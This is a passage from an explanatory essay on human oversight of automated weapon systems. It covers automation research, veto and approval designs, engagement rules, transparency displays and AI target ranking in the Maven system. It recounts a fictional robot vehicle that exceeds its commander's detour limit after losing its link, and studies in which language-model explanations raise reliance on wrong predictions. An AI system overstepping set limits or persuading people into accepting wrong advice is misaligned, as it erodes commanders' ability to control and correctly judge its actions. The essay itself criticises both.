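In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments to test the "lumberjack effect", the prediction that more automation helps while it works but does more harm when it fails. The name comes from a saying about trees, "the higher they are, the farther they fall". Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. Onnasch and her colleagues counted a system as more automated if the machine did more within one of the four stages from acquiring information to carrying out an action, or if it took over a later stage.

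The experiments used different units, so Onnasch and her colleagues ranked the results within each experiment and calculated how closely the ranking followed the degree of automation. A value of +1 means the measure rose with every step up in automation, −1 means it fell with every step, and 0 means it showed no overall tendency to rise or fall.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
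|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Performance after a breakdown suffered most when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included both kinds of automation, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and her colleagues think that people who choose the action themselves keep a better grasp of the situation. They advise keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever it matters that a person can take over, although they found no degree of automation that had benefits without drawbacks.

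The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks. Judging by the published results for each experiment, it averages only two experiments, because the other four did not measure a takeover. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Failure meant that the automation stopped completely and people did the job by hand. An air defence crew is more likely to face a plausible wrong label, and nobody can steer an interceptor by hand.

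Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same pattern among expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full nuclear plant simulator, and reported that it was absent. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the simulation and its measures were unsuited to testing it. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had doubted that experiments on simple systems can predict performance in complex ones, because they share Perrow's view that the two differ in kind. If they are right, each weapon system needs its own test with its own crews. Leaving the choice of action to a person still seems a sensible starting point for that test.

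*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which a computer found and identified the target and the pilot controlled weapon release. With this division of tasks, pilots responded faster to a monitoring task than under full automation, and steered more accurately than when they did everything by hand.

### Approval or veto

Approval and veto give different results only when the person does not answer in time. Suppose software labels 100 tracks hostile, 5 of them are actually friendly, and the officer judges 60 correctly before the deadline. If the other 40 are a typical mix, they contain 38 real threats and 2 friendly aircraft. If the ship fires only with the officer's approval, the 38 threats get through, whereas if it fires unless the officer vetoes, it also fires at the 2 friendly aircraft.

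A slower officer leaves more tracks to the default, but this doesn't change which default is better. That depends on how often the label is wrong and how bad each mistake is. Veto is easy to defend if the 38 threats are missiles heading for the ship. If they are buildings on a target list, approval is clearly better, because most of the 38 missed attacks are only postponed.

The example assumes that the officer pays equal attention in both arrangements. Cowen and Williams doubt this, because giving consent keeps a person engaged. They also describe how automation can hide a problem until the system suddenly fails. A drone boat with seaweed round its propeller may hold its position by running the engine harder, so its operator sees nothing wrong until the engine reaches its limit. Cowen and Williams want the system to show when it is compensating, and to reduce automation as conditions worsen.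 Such warnings matter more when operators can veto an action than when they must approve it, because an operator who sees nothing wrong has no reason to intervene.

### Sharing out the tracks

A system can also shift work between people and machines as conditions change, which engineers call adaptive automation. Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft developed a version at the Dutch research institute TNO, described in *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (2009). Their software assesses the situation continuously and independently of the crew. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, a companion chapter by De Greef and Arciszewski, explains how the work is then divided between crew and software track by track, with four settings for each task.

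| Setting | What the software does |
|---|---|
| ADVICE | Shows its own assessment if the person asks |
| CONSENT | Warns the person when the two assessments differ |
| VETO | Acts on its own assessment and tells the person, who can intervene |
| SYSTEM | Takes over the task entirely |

"Consent" has an unusual meaning here, because the person does the task and the software only points out disagreements.

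Two kinds of trigger change the settings, and the first is workload. Suppose each track needs 10 seconds of attention every two minutes, and the officer should be busy at most 70 per cent of the time. The officer can then handle 8 tracks. If 20 appear, the software takes over 12, starting with those that matter least to the officer's understanding of the situation. It hands them back when things are quiet, because too little work also harms attention.

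The second trigger is a backup for when the officer misses a single track. It activates when the track crosses a critical range, such as the distance by which the ship must have identified it. If that distance is 30 km and an unidentified aircraft 40 km away is approaching at 250 metres per second, the software intervenes after 40 seconds.

Workload is hard to measure. An overloaded officer is likely to neglect the extra task of asking for help, and heart rate and other bodily signs lag behind changes in workload. People who try harder may also show strain while still performing well. De Greef and Arciszewski therefore combine signs of the officer's performance with a workload estimate based on the number and kind of tracks.

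Experimental results for adaptive automation are encouraging. In one simulation, people supervised several vehicles while watching for changes on a map, and software took over target recognition only when they missed too many changes. They noticed more changes and reported a lower workload than people whose recognition software ran all the time. *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams* cites several studies that found similar benefits, including one by de Greef, though most involved one person and one robot. In 2009 Arciszewski and colleagues found no published example of adaptive automation in operational use.

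Workload tends to be highest when the situation is most confusing, so this design may give the software authority just when its labels are least reliable. Arciszewski and colleagues try to prevent this with "working agreements", in which users choose the lowest and highest permitted settings beforehand. A crew could let the software identify airliners at SYSTEM but cap it at CONSENT for engagements. Patriot crews in 2003 had few such intermediate options.

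Cummings's research on controlling Tomahawk missiles in flight pointed to a need for adaptive automation in secondary work, particularly handling messages. Software that held back routine messages while a controller redirected a missile would leave the decision to redirect it with the controller.

### Calling a play

In adaptive automation, the software usually decides when to take over. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman preferred to leave that choice to the person, and called their approach Playbook, after American football. A team practises a set of plays, the quarterback calls one, perhaps changing a detail, and the players fill in the rest.

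At sea, a play for a missile raid might specify which radar mode to use, which ship covers which sector and how many interceptors to keep in reserve. An officer who sees a raid developing calls the play and sets the sector. The software fills in the remaining details, checks that the ships have enough missiles and displays the plan. The officer can change any part of it before the ships carry it out.

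In 2005 Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues tested a simple version of a delegation interface in a simulated game of capture the flag, with up to eight robots a side. People did best when they could mix automated plays with direct control of individual robots, though this slightly increased their workload. Flexible interfaces helped people who ran four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight.

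Calling a play suits experts, who tend to decide by recognising a familiar situation. It also makes misreading the situation more harmful. If the *Vincennes* had had a play for an air attack, its crew might well have called it, and every later step would have been a correct response to an attack that was not happening.

### Rules set before the attack

Navies already make many decisions before an attack. Scharre's history of autonomous weapons describes how Aegis crews write doctrine statements, which set how the system treats tracks with particular characteristics. In the most automatic setting, the ship fires at any track that matches the statement unless someone intervenes. The crew can block every launch with a physical key.

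Commanders also send weapon control orders to whole groups of units. Under "weapons hold", a unit fires only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. The order Eyer alleges the *Gettysburg* was under resembles weapons free. Weapons tight would have made an unidentified jet safer even with the same faulty equipment, though a crew that mistook the jet for a missile could still have fired.

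Limits on area and duration reduce the number of objects a rule can affect. A 60-degree sector covers a sixth of the circle around a ship, and four hours is a sixth of a day. If traffic is spread evenly, a rule with both limits exposes a thirty-sixth as many aircraft as a rule that covers every direction all day. Limiting the target class reduces the number further, provided the software can recognise the class.

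### Calling off a missile in flight

A crew that can abort a missile may be able to fire it and keep thinking while it flies. In Boord and Hoffman's long-range case, the interceptor flies for 76 seconds. If an abort order takes 10 seconds to give and carry out, the crew has 66 seconds after launch to notice a mistake. If the interceptor flies for only 8 seconds, the crew can't abort it in time. A Tomahawk takes nearly two hours to fly 1,000 miles, which makes the option to abort it very valuable.

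An abort is a veto after launch, so the attack continues if nobody acts or the link to the missile fails. The crew may also be slow to abort because they are watching for the hit and getting ready for the next threat. The strike group's staff were similarly slow to order a cease-fire during the *Gettysburg* incident. Giving one person the sole job of looking for reasons to abort would help, although a small crew may have nobody to spare.

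### One threat, one sector, four hours

At midnight a captain expects fast, low missiles from a coast to the east. The captain allows the system to fire without approval at any track that meets all of these conditions:

- it is below 300 metres and closing on the ship at more than 600 metres per second
- it is within a 60-degree sector facing the coast
- it gives no friendly reply to the ship's radio query.

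The rule expires at four in the morning. Everything else needs approval, including slower missiles, which leave the crew about 56 seconds to decide.

The faster missile from the earlier examples appears 27.6 km away and travels at 900 metres per second. If the crew uses all of its 6 seconds to approve, the interceptor meets the missile 5 km from the ship. Under the rule, the interceptor launches 6 seconds sooner and meets it about 7 km out. The gain is larger if four missiles arrive together, because one officer would have only 1.5 seconds to judge each.

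At three o'clock, two friendly jets come back low through the sector because a storm has closed their planned route. They fly at 250 metres per second, one 1.6 km behind the other. The ship's identification equipment has failed without anyone noticing. The radar software then attaches a measurement of the leading jet to the track of the one behind, which is the mistake that Bath describes. In four seconds the track appears to move 2.6 km: the 1 km the jets flew plus the 1.6 km between them. Its apparent speed is therefore 650 metres per second, so the track meets every condition and the ship fires.

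The captain's speed limit, radio query and planned route were sensible safeguards, but all three failed within an hour. An officer whose display showed a missile 6 seconds from the deadline might also have approved the shot. However, at the jets' true speed, more than 70 seconds remained, and a few more radar readings would probably have exposed the error.

The captain could use part of the time saved to catch this mistake by requiring the track to stay above 600 metres per second for another four seconds. The interceptor would still meet a real missile almost 6 km out. The captain could also set the rule to switch off when the identification equipment fails a test, the data link goes down or a friendly aircraft changes route. But an enemy could then disable the ship's fastest defence just before an attack by jamming the link, so the captain has to decide which failure is more acceptable.

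The four-hour limit matters at least as much as the other conditions, because a rule that is sensible when the threat is high can be reckless on an ordinary patrol. Suppose, using invented rates, that the crew would miss half of the 6-second approvals and that the rule causes one wrong launch in 10,000 hours of use. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 each hour, relying on approval leaves a missile unanswered about once in 2,000 hours, five times as often as the rule causes a wrong launch. On an ordinary patrol, with a chance of 1 in 100,000, relying on approval leaves a missile unanswered about once in 200,000 hours, and wrong launches under the rule are 20 times as common.

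### Command instead of control

Diplomats and researchers have long discussed human oversight of weapons in terms of "meaningful human control". Hepworth and colleagues find four common elements in earlier definitions: a trained operator with clear information, the operator's ability to intervene in time, a predictable and reliable system, and someone accountable for the system throughout its life. They think this demands too much supervision in a war, where an enemy jams communication links and speed is an advantage. They propose "meaningful human command", in which a commander sets the purpose and limits and the machine works out the rest.

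Hepworth and colleagues illustrate it with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to stay hidden and to report any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7 per cent detour, the vehicle's message does not get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the message later and approves. An earlier author had reached mixed verdicts on whether machines can follow the principles of mission command. Based on this story, Hepworth and colleagues raise several of those verdicts to a qualified or full "yes".

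The ambulance example is invented, so its success is weak evidence, and the same logic would be alarming in an armed vehicle. The ambulance gained more freedom to act because its link had failed. An enemy could therefore loosen an armed vehicle's limits by jamming it, and later approval could not undo an attack. An armed vehicle should hold fire when it reaches a limit and cannot contact its commander. It would sometimes fail in its mission, but this is the safer default given Hepworth and colleagues' own point about jamming.

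The phrase comes from Devitt (2023), in a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, which proposes a different model. In an "advance control directive", commanders and experts would settle, without time pressure, what an autonomous system may do. The model is the advance care directive, in which patients say what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders and experts would first study the system in simulation, slowing down systems that act too fast to follow and speeding up those that do almost nothing for weeks. After an incident, investigators could compare what happened with the directive.

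This would improve the captain's midnight rule, because a slowed simulation might have exposed the mixed-up tracks. The medical comparison is weaker, because patients decide about their own bodies, while the captain decides about other people. A doctor or relative is also usually at the bedside and can notice that the directive doesn't fit the situation, but nobody was in that position for the captain's rule at three in the morning. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for such a contract and does not set out specific legal or ethical requirements.

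NATO research has mostly kept the word "control". In a 2019 paper for the alliance's science and technology organisation, Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher of the British defence laboratory Dstl set out what a person needs to have control, including a real choice, a way to affect the system, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation and the ability to predict what the system will do. At midnight the captain had the first three and could predict the system fairly well, but could not know what the situation would be at 3 a.m.

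### The system as a dog

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests treating opaque AI systems roughly as soldiers treat combat dogs. A handler cannot see how the dog reaches a decision, but has learned when it is likely to misbehave and is responsible for letting it off the leash. Wood wants an AI system's future handlers to be present while developers train it, try to trick it, and help with repairs after a mission. In the field, they would have a duty to halt a strike that seemed too dangerous.

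Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs has limits. One dog's mistake doesn't spread to other dogs, but a fault in networked software can spread to many weapons at once. The warning signs also differ, because dogs fail through fear or frenzy and software fails through bad data or enemy interference. Handlers may also grow too attached, and Wood cites a report of a bomb disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot.

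The proposal might have helped the Patriot crews of 2003, because a crew that had spent weeks trying to fool the system could have learned that it confused aircraft with missiles. But handlers' instincts, like other expert intuition, depend on regular patterns, and a software update can change those patterns overnight. Wood only sketches the proposal and reports no trial in which handlers tried to predict an AI system's errors. Such a trial would be fairly easy to run by comparing people who had done the training with people who had only read the manual.

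### Does a decision made at midnight cover a target at three?

The captain's rule was a judgement about a kind of object, and it applied in one place for four hours. It can stand in for a judgement about a particular target if it covers every fact that would have changed the captain's mind and the system can detect those facts. A rule comes close to meeting this standard for an object that really is flying at the ship at 900 metres per second, just above the sea, because little else about the object would make a captain hold fire. The standard is not met for a house on a target list, because its use and the people inside can change within minutes, and the sensors may not detect the change.

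An early decision also goes out of date. If there is a 5 per cent chance each hour that something relevant changes, the chance that the decision is based on outdated information is about 19 per cent after four hours and 71 per cent after a day. A later check can update the decision, but only if the person checking looks for what has changed and has the authority to cancel the attack.

Devitt, Wood, and Hepworth and colleagues all devote much of their work to showing that a responsible person can always be found, and they largely succeed. Whether the law accepts a decision made in advance is a separate question. In the example, the captain is plainly responsible for the rule, the sector and the expiry time. But neither the captain nor anyone else made a judgement about the two friendly jets in that sector before the ship fired.

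## Can displays and explanations help a person judge in time?

Under the captain's midnight rule, nobody looked at a track before the ship fired. When an officer does look, the screen largely determines what the officer can check in the seconds available. A good display leaves more of that time for judgment because the officer spends less of it searching for facts or trying to remember them. Bad displays use up the time, or make the crew more confident but no more accurate.

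Designers in this field usually aim for calibrated trust, so a display should widen the gap between how often people accept right recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones. If a crew accepts 90 per cent of right recommendations and 60 per cent of wrong ones, and a new display raises those figures to 95 and 80, the crew trusts the system more but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 15. Over 1,000 recommendations to attack, 50 of them wrong, the crew would approve about 48 more correct attacks and 10 more wrong ones.

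### What TADMUS put on the screen

The US Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) after the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes how the programme began by studying what captains and tactical action officers do. In 87 per cent of the exchanges about what was going on, the officers matched events to ones they had met before. In another 12 per cent, they built a story to explain something that did not fit.

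The existing displays worked poorly for experienced officers in simulated missions. Officers mixed up track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and attributed one track's actions to another. Some kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of what they learned later. These errors closely resemble those in the leading explanations of the *Vincennes* shootdown.

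The team built a prototype that left the decision with the officers. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, distinguish a "command" display, which gives an instruction without reasons, from a "status" display, which gives the facts behind it. They wanted mostly the second kind, because officers had asked for the raw data before deciding to engage. Three parts of the screen matter most here:

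- A track history plotted the object's altitude and range over time, along with the reach of its likely weapons and of the ship's own.
- A "basis for assessment" panel listed the evidence for and against treating the track as a threat, and the assumptions an officer had to make to accept either answer.
- A "response manager" drew a bar for each action due against the track, such as a warning or jamming, with the earliest and latest point at which it would work. A pointer marked where the track was now.

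Displaying the assumptions behind an assessment can prompt an officer to check them. For example, treating an aircraft as a threat may require assuming that it carries a weapon, and an officer who sees this in writing may think of sending a friendly aircraft to look.

The prototype also displayed its own classification of threat or non-threat, so it was not neutral. A revised version has an arrow that shows whether a track is climbing or descending. Jaffe had asked RCA for much the same thing in the mid-1970s.

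### Eight crews

Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version with eight expert teams in a simulated combat centre. Each team ran two peacekeeping scenarios with its usual displays and two with the prototype added, for a total of 32 runs. The scenarios included many tracks in a short time, a good number of which were ambiguous.

At set moments, the researchers asked each team which tracks mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams using the prototype named significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario. By the end there was no difference, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious. Teams using the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. The prototype therefore seems to have saved time, although Morrison and colleagues do not give the saving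 in seconds.

There is little evidence on whether the prototype protects friendly and neutral aircraft. The officers rated the basis-for-assessment panel highly for avoiding attacks on these aircraft, but the experiment did not measure whether it prevented any. The researchers had expected better-informed teams to delay provocative steps, such as warning an aircraft or pointing a fire-control radar at it, but teams took as many of these steps with the prototype as without it. Several experts argued afterwards that such steps were a poor measure in these scenarios. They may be right, but they would probably have accepted the measure if the result had favored the prototype.

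Officers also looked most often at the top half of the screen, which showed the track's current data, its history and the actions due. The bottom half showed the evidence for and against the track's label. Officers said this evidence helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time, so a hurried crew will tend to skip the panel best suited to catching a wrong label.

The crews exchanged less basic data by voice because the screen already showed it. This frees attention but leaves fewer chances for a second person to catch a mistake. However, teams using the prototype asked slightly more often which track an unclear order referred to, apparently because officers had started to refer to tracks more precisely. This difference was not statistically significant.

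The test conditions favored the prototype. According to Hutchins and colleagues, the scenario generator fed it data directly, whereas a ship would rely on its sensors. The crews had to judge ambiguous tracks, but they did not have to cope with a failed identification system or a data link that had been down for three hours, as on the *Gettysburg*.

The researchers also could not tell how much each panel contributed. One panel used coloured squares to compare each track with typical threats. Hutchins and colleagues praise it for letting officers see the details of a radar emission without calling the operator, but Morrison and colleagues reported that users disliked it and did not use it as intended, and dropped it after the test. Johnston, Paris and Smith later set out plans in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* for a last round of research that would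 combine the display with team training.

### What the machine proposes, why, and how sure it is

TADMUS mainly displayed facts about the aircraft. When software recommends a plan, the person also needs facts about the software. In 2014 Jessie Chen and her colleagues in US Army research proposed a model of what to show, based on the three parts of situation awareness. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), an Australian defence review, explains the model's levels. The examples below come from experiments with unmanned vehicles.

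| Level | What the person learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the software is doing or proposing | Send a particular vehicle to search a sector |
| 2 | Why | The vehicle's speed, sensor coverage and suitability |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | Fog may affect the vehicle's speed, but by how much is uncertain |

Mercado and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and the software recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. Each participant did eight missions with the basic plan only, eight with reasons added, and eight with reasons and uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, the first choice was wrong because the software had not accounted for outside information, such as the commander's intent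 or a new intelligence message.

When the screen showed the reasons for a plan, people correctly accepted good plans 87 per cent of the time, about 11 points more than when it showed the plan alone. Adding information about uncertainty raised this to 89 per cent, which was not a significant difference. Mercado and colleagues report that overall performance, which also included rejecting bad plans, rose with transparency. If the uncertainty information improved performance further, it must have done so mostly by helping people reject bad plans, which matters more for human oversight than accepting good ones.

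Neither workload nor response time rose, which is surprising because reading takes time. In a similar experiment by Stowers and colleagues, one explanation of a plan ran to 24 words. At a typical reading speed of about four words a second, that takes 6 seconds, which is the entire decision window against the fast missile. The reasons may have added no time or workload in the planning task because people didn't have to work them out themselves, but an officer facing a missile saves no effort or time this way. Chen and her colleagues suggested that a person in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected result, but that leaves out the reasons, which did most to improve correct acceptance in Mercado's experiment.

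The errors in this experiment were also of a kind that explanations can expose. If the software justifies a plan by speed and sensor coverage, a person who has just read the commander's message can see that the message is not among the reasons. But if the software had misidentified a boat, its reasons would have been consistent with the mistake. The software was also wrong in 37.5 per cent of missions, so participants had little chance to grow complacent.

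Other tests of the model produced mixed results. In one by Wright and colleagues, software recommended new routes for a convoy. Giving the reason for a recommendation, such as dense fog in the area, improved decisions only marginally. When the researchers added the time of the fog report, decisions got no better, and by one of the measures in Bhaskara's review they got worse. Bhaskara concludes that some transparency helps and too much can hurt, but nobody has established how much is too much. Chen co-wrote several of these studies, so more tests by people with no stake in the model would be useful.

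### Showing doubt, and where a fact came from

In one encouraging military study from the 1980s, cited by Hutchins and colleagues, Tolcott and Marvin found that displays which made doubts about enemy positions explicit reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits a first guess, among Army intelligence analysts. However, the analysts were not under the time pressure of an incoming missile.

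The effect on trust varies between experiments. In Mercado's experiment, trust rose only when the screen included uncertainty. In Selkowitz and colleagues' experiment, showing reasons raised trust but showing uncertainty did not. Participants in that study also understood the situation better with reasons and predictions than with the basic display, but this improvement disappeared when the screen also showed uncertainty. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, also found that showing uncertainty did not raise trust further.

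A display may help even if it leaves trust unchanged, since a warning about doubtful advice should lower trust in that advice. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) claims that people calibrated their trust better as transparency increased. But people do not necessarily like more transparent displays. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of a screen for managing unmanned vehicles, usability seemed to fall when the screen showed uncertainty, even though performance rose. A navy that chose displays based on crews' preferences might well choose ones that crews perform worse with.

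The age and source of a fact matter as much as the confidence attached to it. The revised TADMUS display shows how long ago an alert occurred, because officers wanted to know this and would otherwise have had to calculate it from two clock times. In Wright's convoy experiment, the report time seems to have confused people. They knew how old the fog report was, but not how an hour-old report should affect the route. A ship's crew faces the same problem with a friendly identification reply from 40 seconds ago, unless they know how often such replies attach to the wrong track.

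This question remains unsettled for newer target-recognition software. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* says military decision support still lacks an effective way to display uncertainty. It proposes a simulation to compare ways of displaying it, with AI-aided target recognition as the test case, but offers no results yet.

### Explanations that persuade

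A rule-based combat system can list the rules that a track met, but a machine-learning classifier has no such list. Designers usually add a second program that estimates which parts of the input mattered, or have a language model write a justification. These explanations can seem plausible even when they are wrong.

Recent experiments on this mostly come from outside the military. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a civilian study, people received a prediction either alone or with an explanation written by a language model. Those who got explanations relied on the predictions more, and the increase came largely from cases where the prediction was wrong. Their decisions were no more accurate. This matches the pattern in the invented 95 and 80 per cent example, although the paper describes this part of its analysis as exploratory.

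The explanations also slowed people down, and people took by far the longest with the most persuasive style. The measured times understate the delay because the explanation appeared word by word and the researchers started the clock only once it was complete. At the reading speed assumed above, a 40-word explanation would add about 10 seconds. That would fit in a 20-minute target review, but it would take up nearly a fifth of the 56-second window and is longer than the whole 6-second one.

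Reasons helped in Mercado's experiment but not here, and the tasks differ too much to say firmly why. But Mercado's participants got a short list of factors, which they could compare with messages the software had not used. A paragraph of argument gives the reader less to check. An explanation probably helps when it contains at least one claim that the person can test against independent evidence, and a commander could reasonably make that a higher priority than eloquence.

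Gaube and colleagues, in their 2026 framework for oversight, write that explanations and displays of uncertainty "may be prerequisites for effective oversight". A person with no information about why the software chose a target can hardly judge the choice, but the civilian results show that an explanation can also make the judgement worse, so they are right to say only "may".

### Making people answer first

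Designers can also slow people down on purpose, using what researchers call cognitive forcing functions. Medicine and aviation have long used these in the form of checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, reports that in earlier research, making people consider why a suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance significantly more than ordinary explanations did. People often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome, which matches the result for uncertainty displays.

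The simplest version requires people to record their own judgement before they see the advice. This may help, because *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), on emergency medical services, cites research in which people relied more on an AI's suggestion when they had little time to look at the case first. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), also about emergency medicine, describes a civilian experiment under time pressure in which people who saw the advice first were faster than those who answered first, and about as accurate. Similar overall accuracy could still hide a difference, because people who answer first may accept less bad advice but also reject more good advice.

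The drone-strike experiment by Holbrook and colleagues should also lower expectations of having people record a judgement before they see the machine's, because participants answered first and still usually gave in when the robot disagreed. Asking people for their reasons as well might make them defend their judgement, but it takes longer.

Giving people more time after the advice doesn't reliably help either. *From 911 to Hospital* cites studies in which extra time reduced blind acceptance, while *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* cites one in which people with more time were more likely to drop their own answer and take the AI's. Both findings could be right if the advice in the second study was mostly good. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), another civilian experiment, people deliberated longer when more was at stake, yet tended to accept more wrong advice.

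People may spend some of the extra time searching rather than judging. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) compared an augmented-reality view with a flat map, again outside the military. People took longer with the augmented view, but they spent part of the extra time looking around before they had found two options to compare. If a trial reports only total response time, readers could mistake this searching for careful thought.

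The time added by friction is easiest to calculate for the target list. If reviewers spend 2 minutes on independent judgement in addition to each 20-minute review, 1,000 targets take 22,000 minutes, and the headquarters needs 16 reviewers on duty instead of 14. On a ship, an officer with 56 seconds could spare perhaps 10 seconds. The software's answer would also be hard to hide, because the colour and shape of the symbol on the map already show the label. Judging before seeing the software's answer therefore suits deliberate targeting much better than air defence.

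All these civilian findings need repeating with military crews. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey by a different Chen, cites a review of 76 mostly laboratory studies of people working with autonomous systems.

### One track, two screens

Suppose the software on a cruiser classes an approaching object as hostile with 80 per cent confidence. The ship has also received a valid friendly reply that seems to come from the same object. The first display shows only "hostile". The second, borrowing from TADMUS, shows this:

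- Hostile, 80 per cent, calculated without the friendly reply
- For: low, fast, closing on the ship
- Against: valid friendly reply, 40 seconds old
- To accept "hostile", assume that the reply came from another aircraft
- Identification equipment: passed its last test 10 minutes ago

The officer with the first display has no reason to hesitate. How much the conflict should matter to the other officer depends on how often each kind of aircraft produces such a reply. Assume that 90 per cent of friendly aircraft do, and that 5 per cent of hostile tracks pick one up by mistake. Confidence of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1 that the object is hostile, so

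odds after the reply = 4 × 0.05 / 0.90 = 0.22

which is a probability of about 18 per cent. The officer should now think the object is probably friendly.

A display that shows a confidence figure next to a conflicting signal, without stating whether the figure already accounts for that signal, can lead an officer to count the signal twice. If the 80 per cent figure already accounts for the reply, the object is still 80 per cent likely to be hostile, and an officer who discounts the figure again will hold fire on a probable missile.

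Of 100 tracks that resemble this one before any reply is received, 80 are hostile and 20 are friendly. A friendly reply then appears on 18 of the friendly tracks and 4 of the hostile ones.

| What happens | Friendly aircraft attacked | Threats not fired at |
|---|---|---|
| Label only, officer approves every attack | 20 | 0 |
| Conflict shown, officer holds fire on all 22 conflicting tracks | 2 | 4 |
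| Conflict shown, officer follows the label on half of them anyway | 11 | 2 |
| Conflict shown and obeyed, but 30% of hostile tracks pick up a stray reply | 2 | 24 |
| Conflict display in use, but the equipment has failed and no replies arrive | 20 | 0 |

In the second row, the display saves 18 friendly aircraft but lets 4 threats through. In the fourth row, a reply is weak evidence that a track is friendly, since a track with one is still 57 per cent likely to be hostile. The screen looks the same in both cases, so crews need to know the signal's error rate as well as its content.

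The last row shows the *Gettysburg* problem, and the line about the equipment test is there to reveal it. A display should always make "no friendly reply" look different from "unable to receive friendly replies."

Suppose the fuller display takes 5 seconds to read and the label takes 1. Reading the display for all 100 tracks adds 400 seconds, but reading it only for the 22 with a conflict adds 88. Against the slow missile, an officer who spends 5 seconds reading the display still has 51 left, enough to query the object again or call it on the radio. Unlike looking longer at the percentage, these steps can settle the conflict.

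Against the fast missile, the officer has 1 second left, so nobody has time to resolve the doubt that the display has revealed. The captain therefore needs to decide beforehand whether a recent friendly reply rules out firing.

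## What changes when AI finds and ranks the targets?

An air defence officer judges objects that are already approaching the ship. A headquarters planning air strikes has to find its targets first, perhaps across a whole country, and machine learning now does much of the searching. The software therefore influences which targets a person judges, as well as how long they have for each one. The best documented example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven. The American company Palantir makes it for the US military.

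### From a satellite image to an order

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Much of the technical detail is secret, but a simplified version of the sequence might begin with a satellite photographing a long vehicle parked under trees.

The image enters Maven along with drone video, radar data and intercepted signals. A detection model, trained on pictures that people labelled, draws a box round the vehicle and adds a label and score, such as "missile launcher, 0.7". Software then combines the detection with other information about the same place, perhaps a radio signal from the wood or a database entry listing a missile unit nearby. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called the result a "common operating picture", according to the Arms Control Association's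 *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

If analysts accept the detection, they nominate the vehicle as a target. Maven can also rank targets and recommend weapons, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). The same software then sends the request to whoever has authority to approve it, and on to a firing unit. John Cogbill, a general in the corps, summarized the process for an audience in 2024 as taking in data, running AI on it to find potential targets, and passing them digitally to a shooter (MeriTalk, 2024). He said that passing a target to a shooter now took less than a minute, according to C4ISRNET.

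The person who approves targets sees only those that the earlier steps selected. Suppose an area holds 200 launchers and 10,000 ordinary lorries. The model marks 60 per cent of the launchers (120) and mistakes 1 per cent of the lorries (100) for launchers. Analysts remove 80 of the marked lorries and, by mistake, 20 of the marked launchers, which leaves 100 launchers and 20 lorries. The top-ranked half goes to the commander. If the ranking does not separate launchers from lorries, the commander receives 50 launchers and 10 lorries.

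The commander can reject the 10 lorries if something on the screen shows that they are not launchers. But the screen does not show the 80 launchers that the model missed, the 20 that the analysts discarded, or the 50 further down the list. An opinion article in War on the Rocks calls this a "triage trap", because the software determines which options the commander considers.

Someone also has to set a threshold, the score above which a detection counts, before anyone looks at a particular vehicle. With a lower threshold, the system might find 160 of the launchers but also mark 300 lorries. That could be acceptable in an empty desert with plenty of analysts but reckless in a town. Maven also adapts its screens to each user's role and security clearance, Probasco writes, so an analyst and the commander who relies on that analyst may see different evidence.

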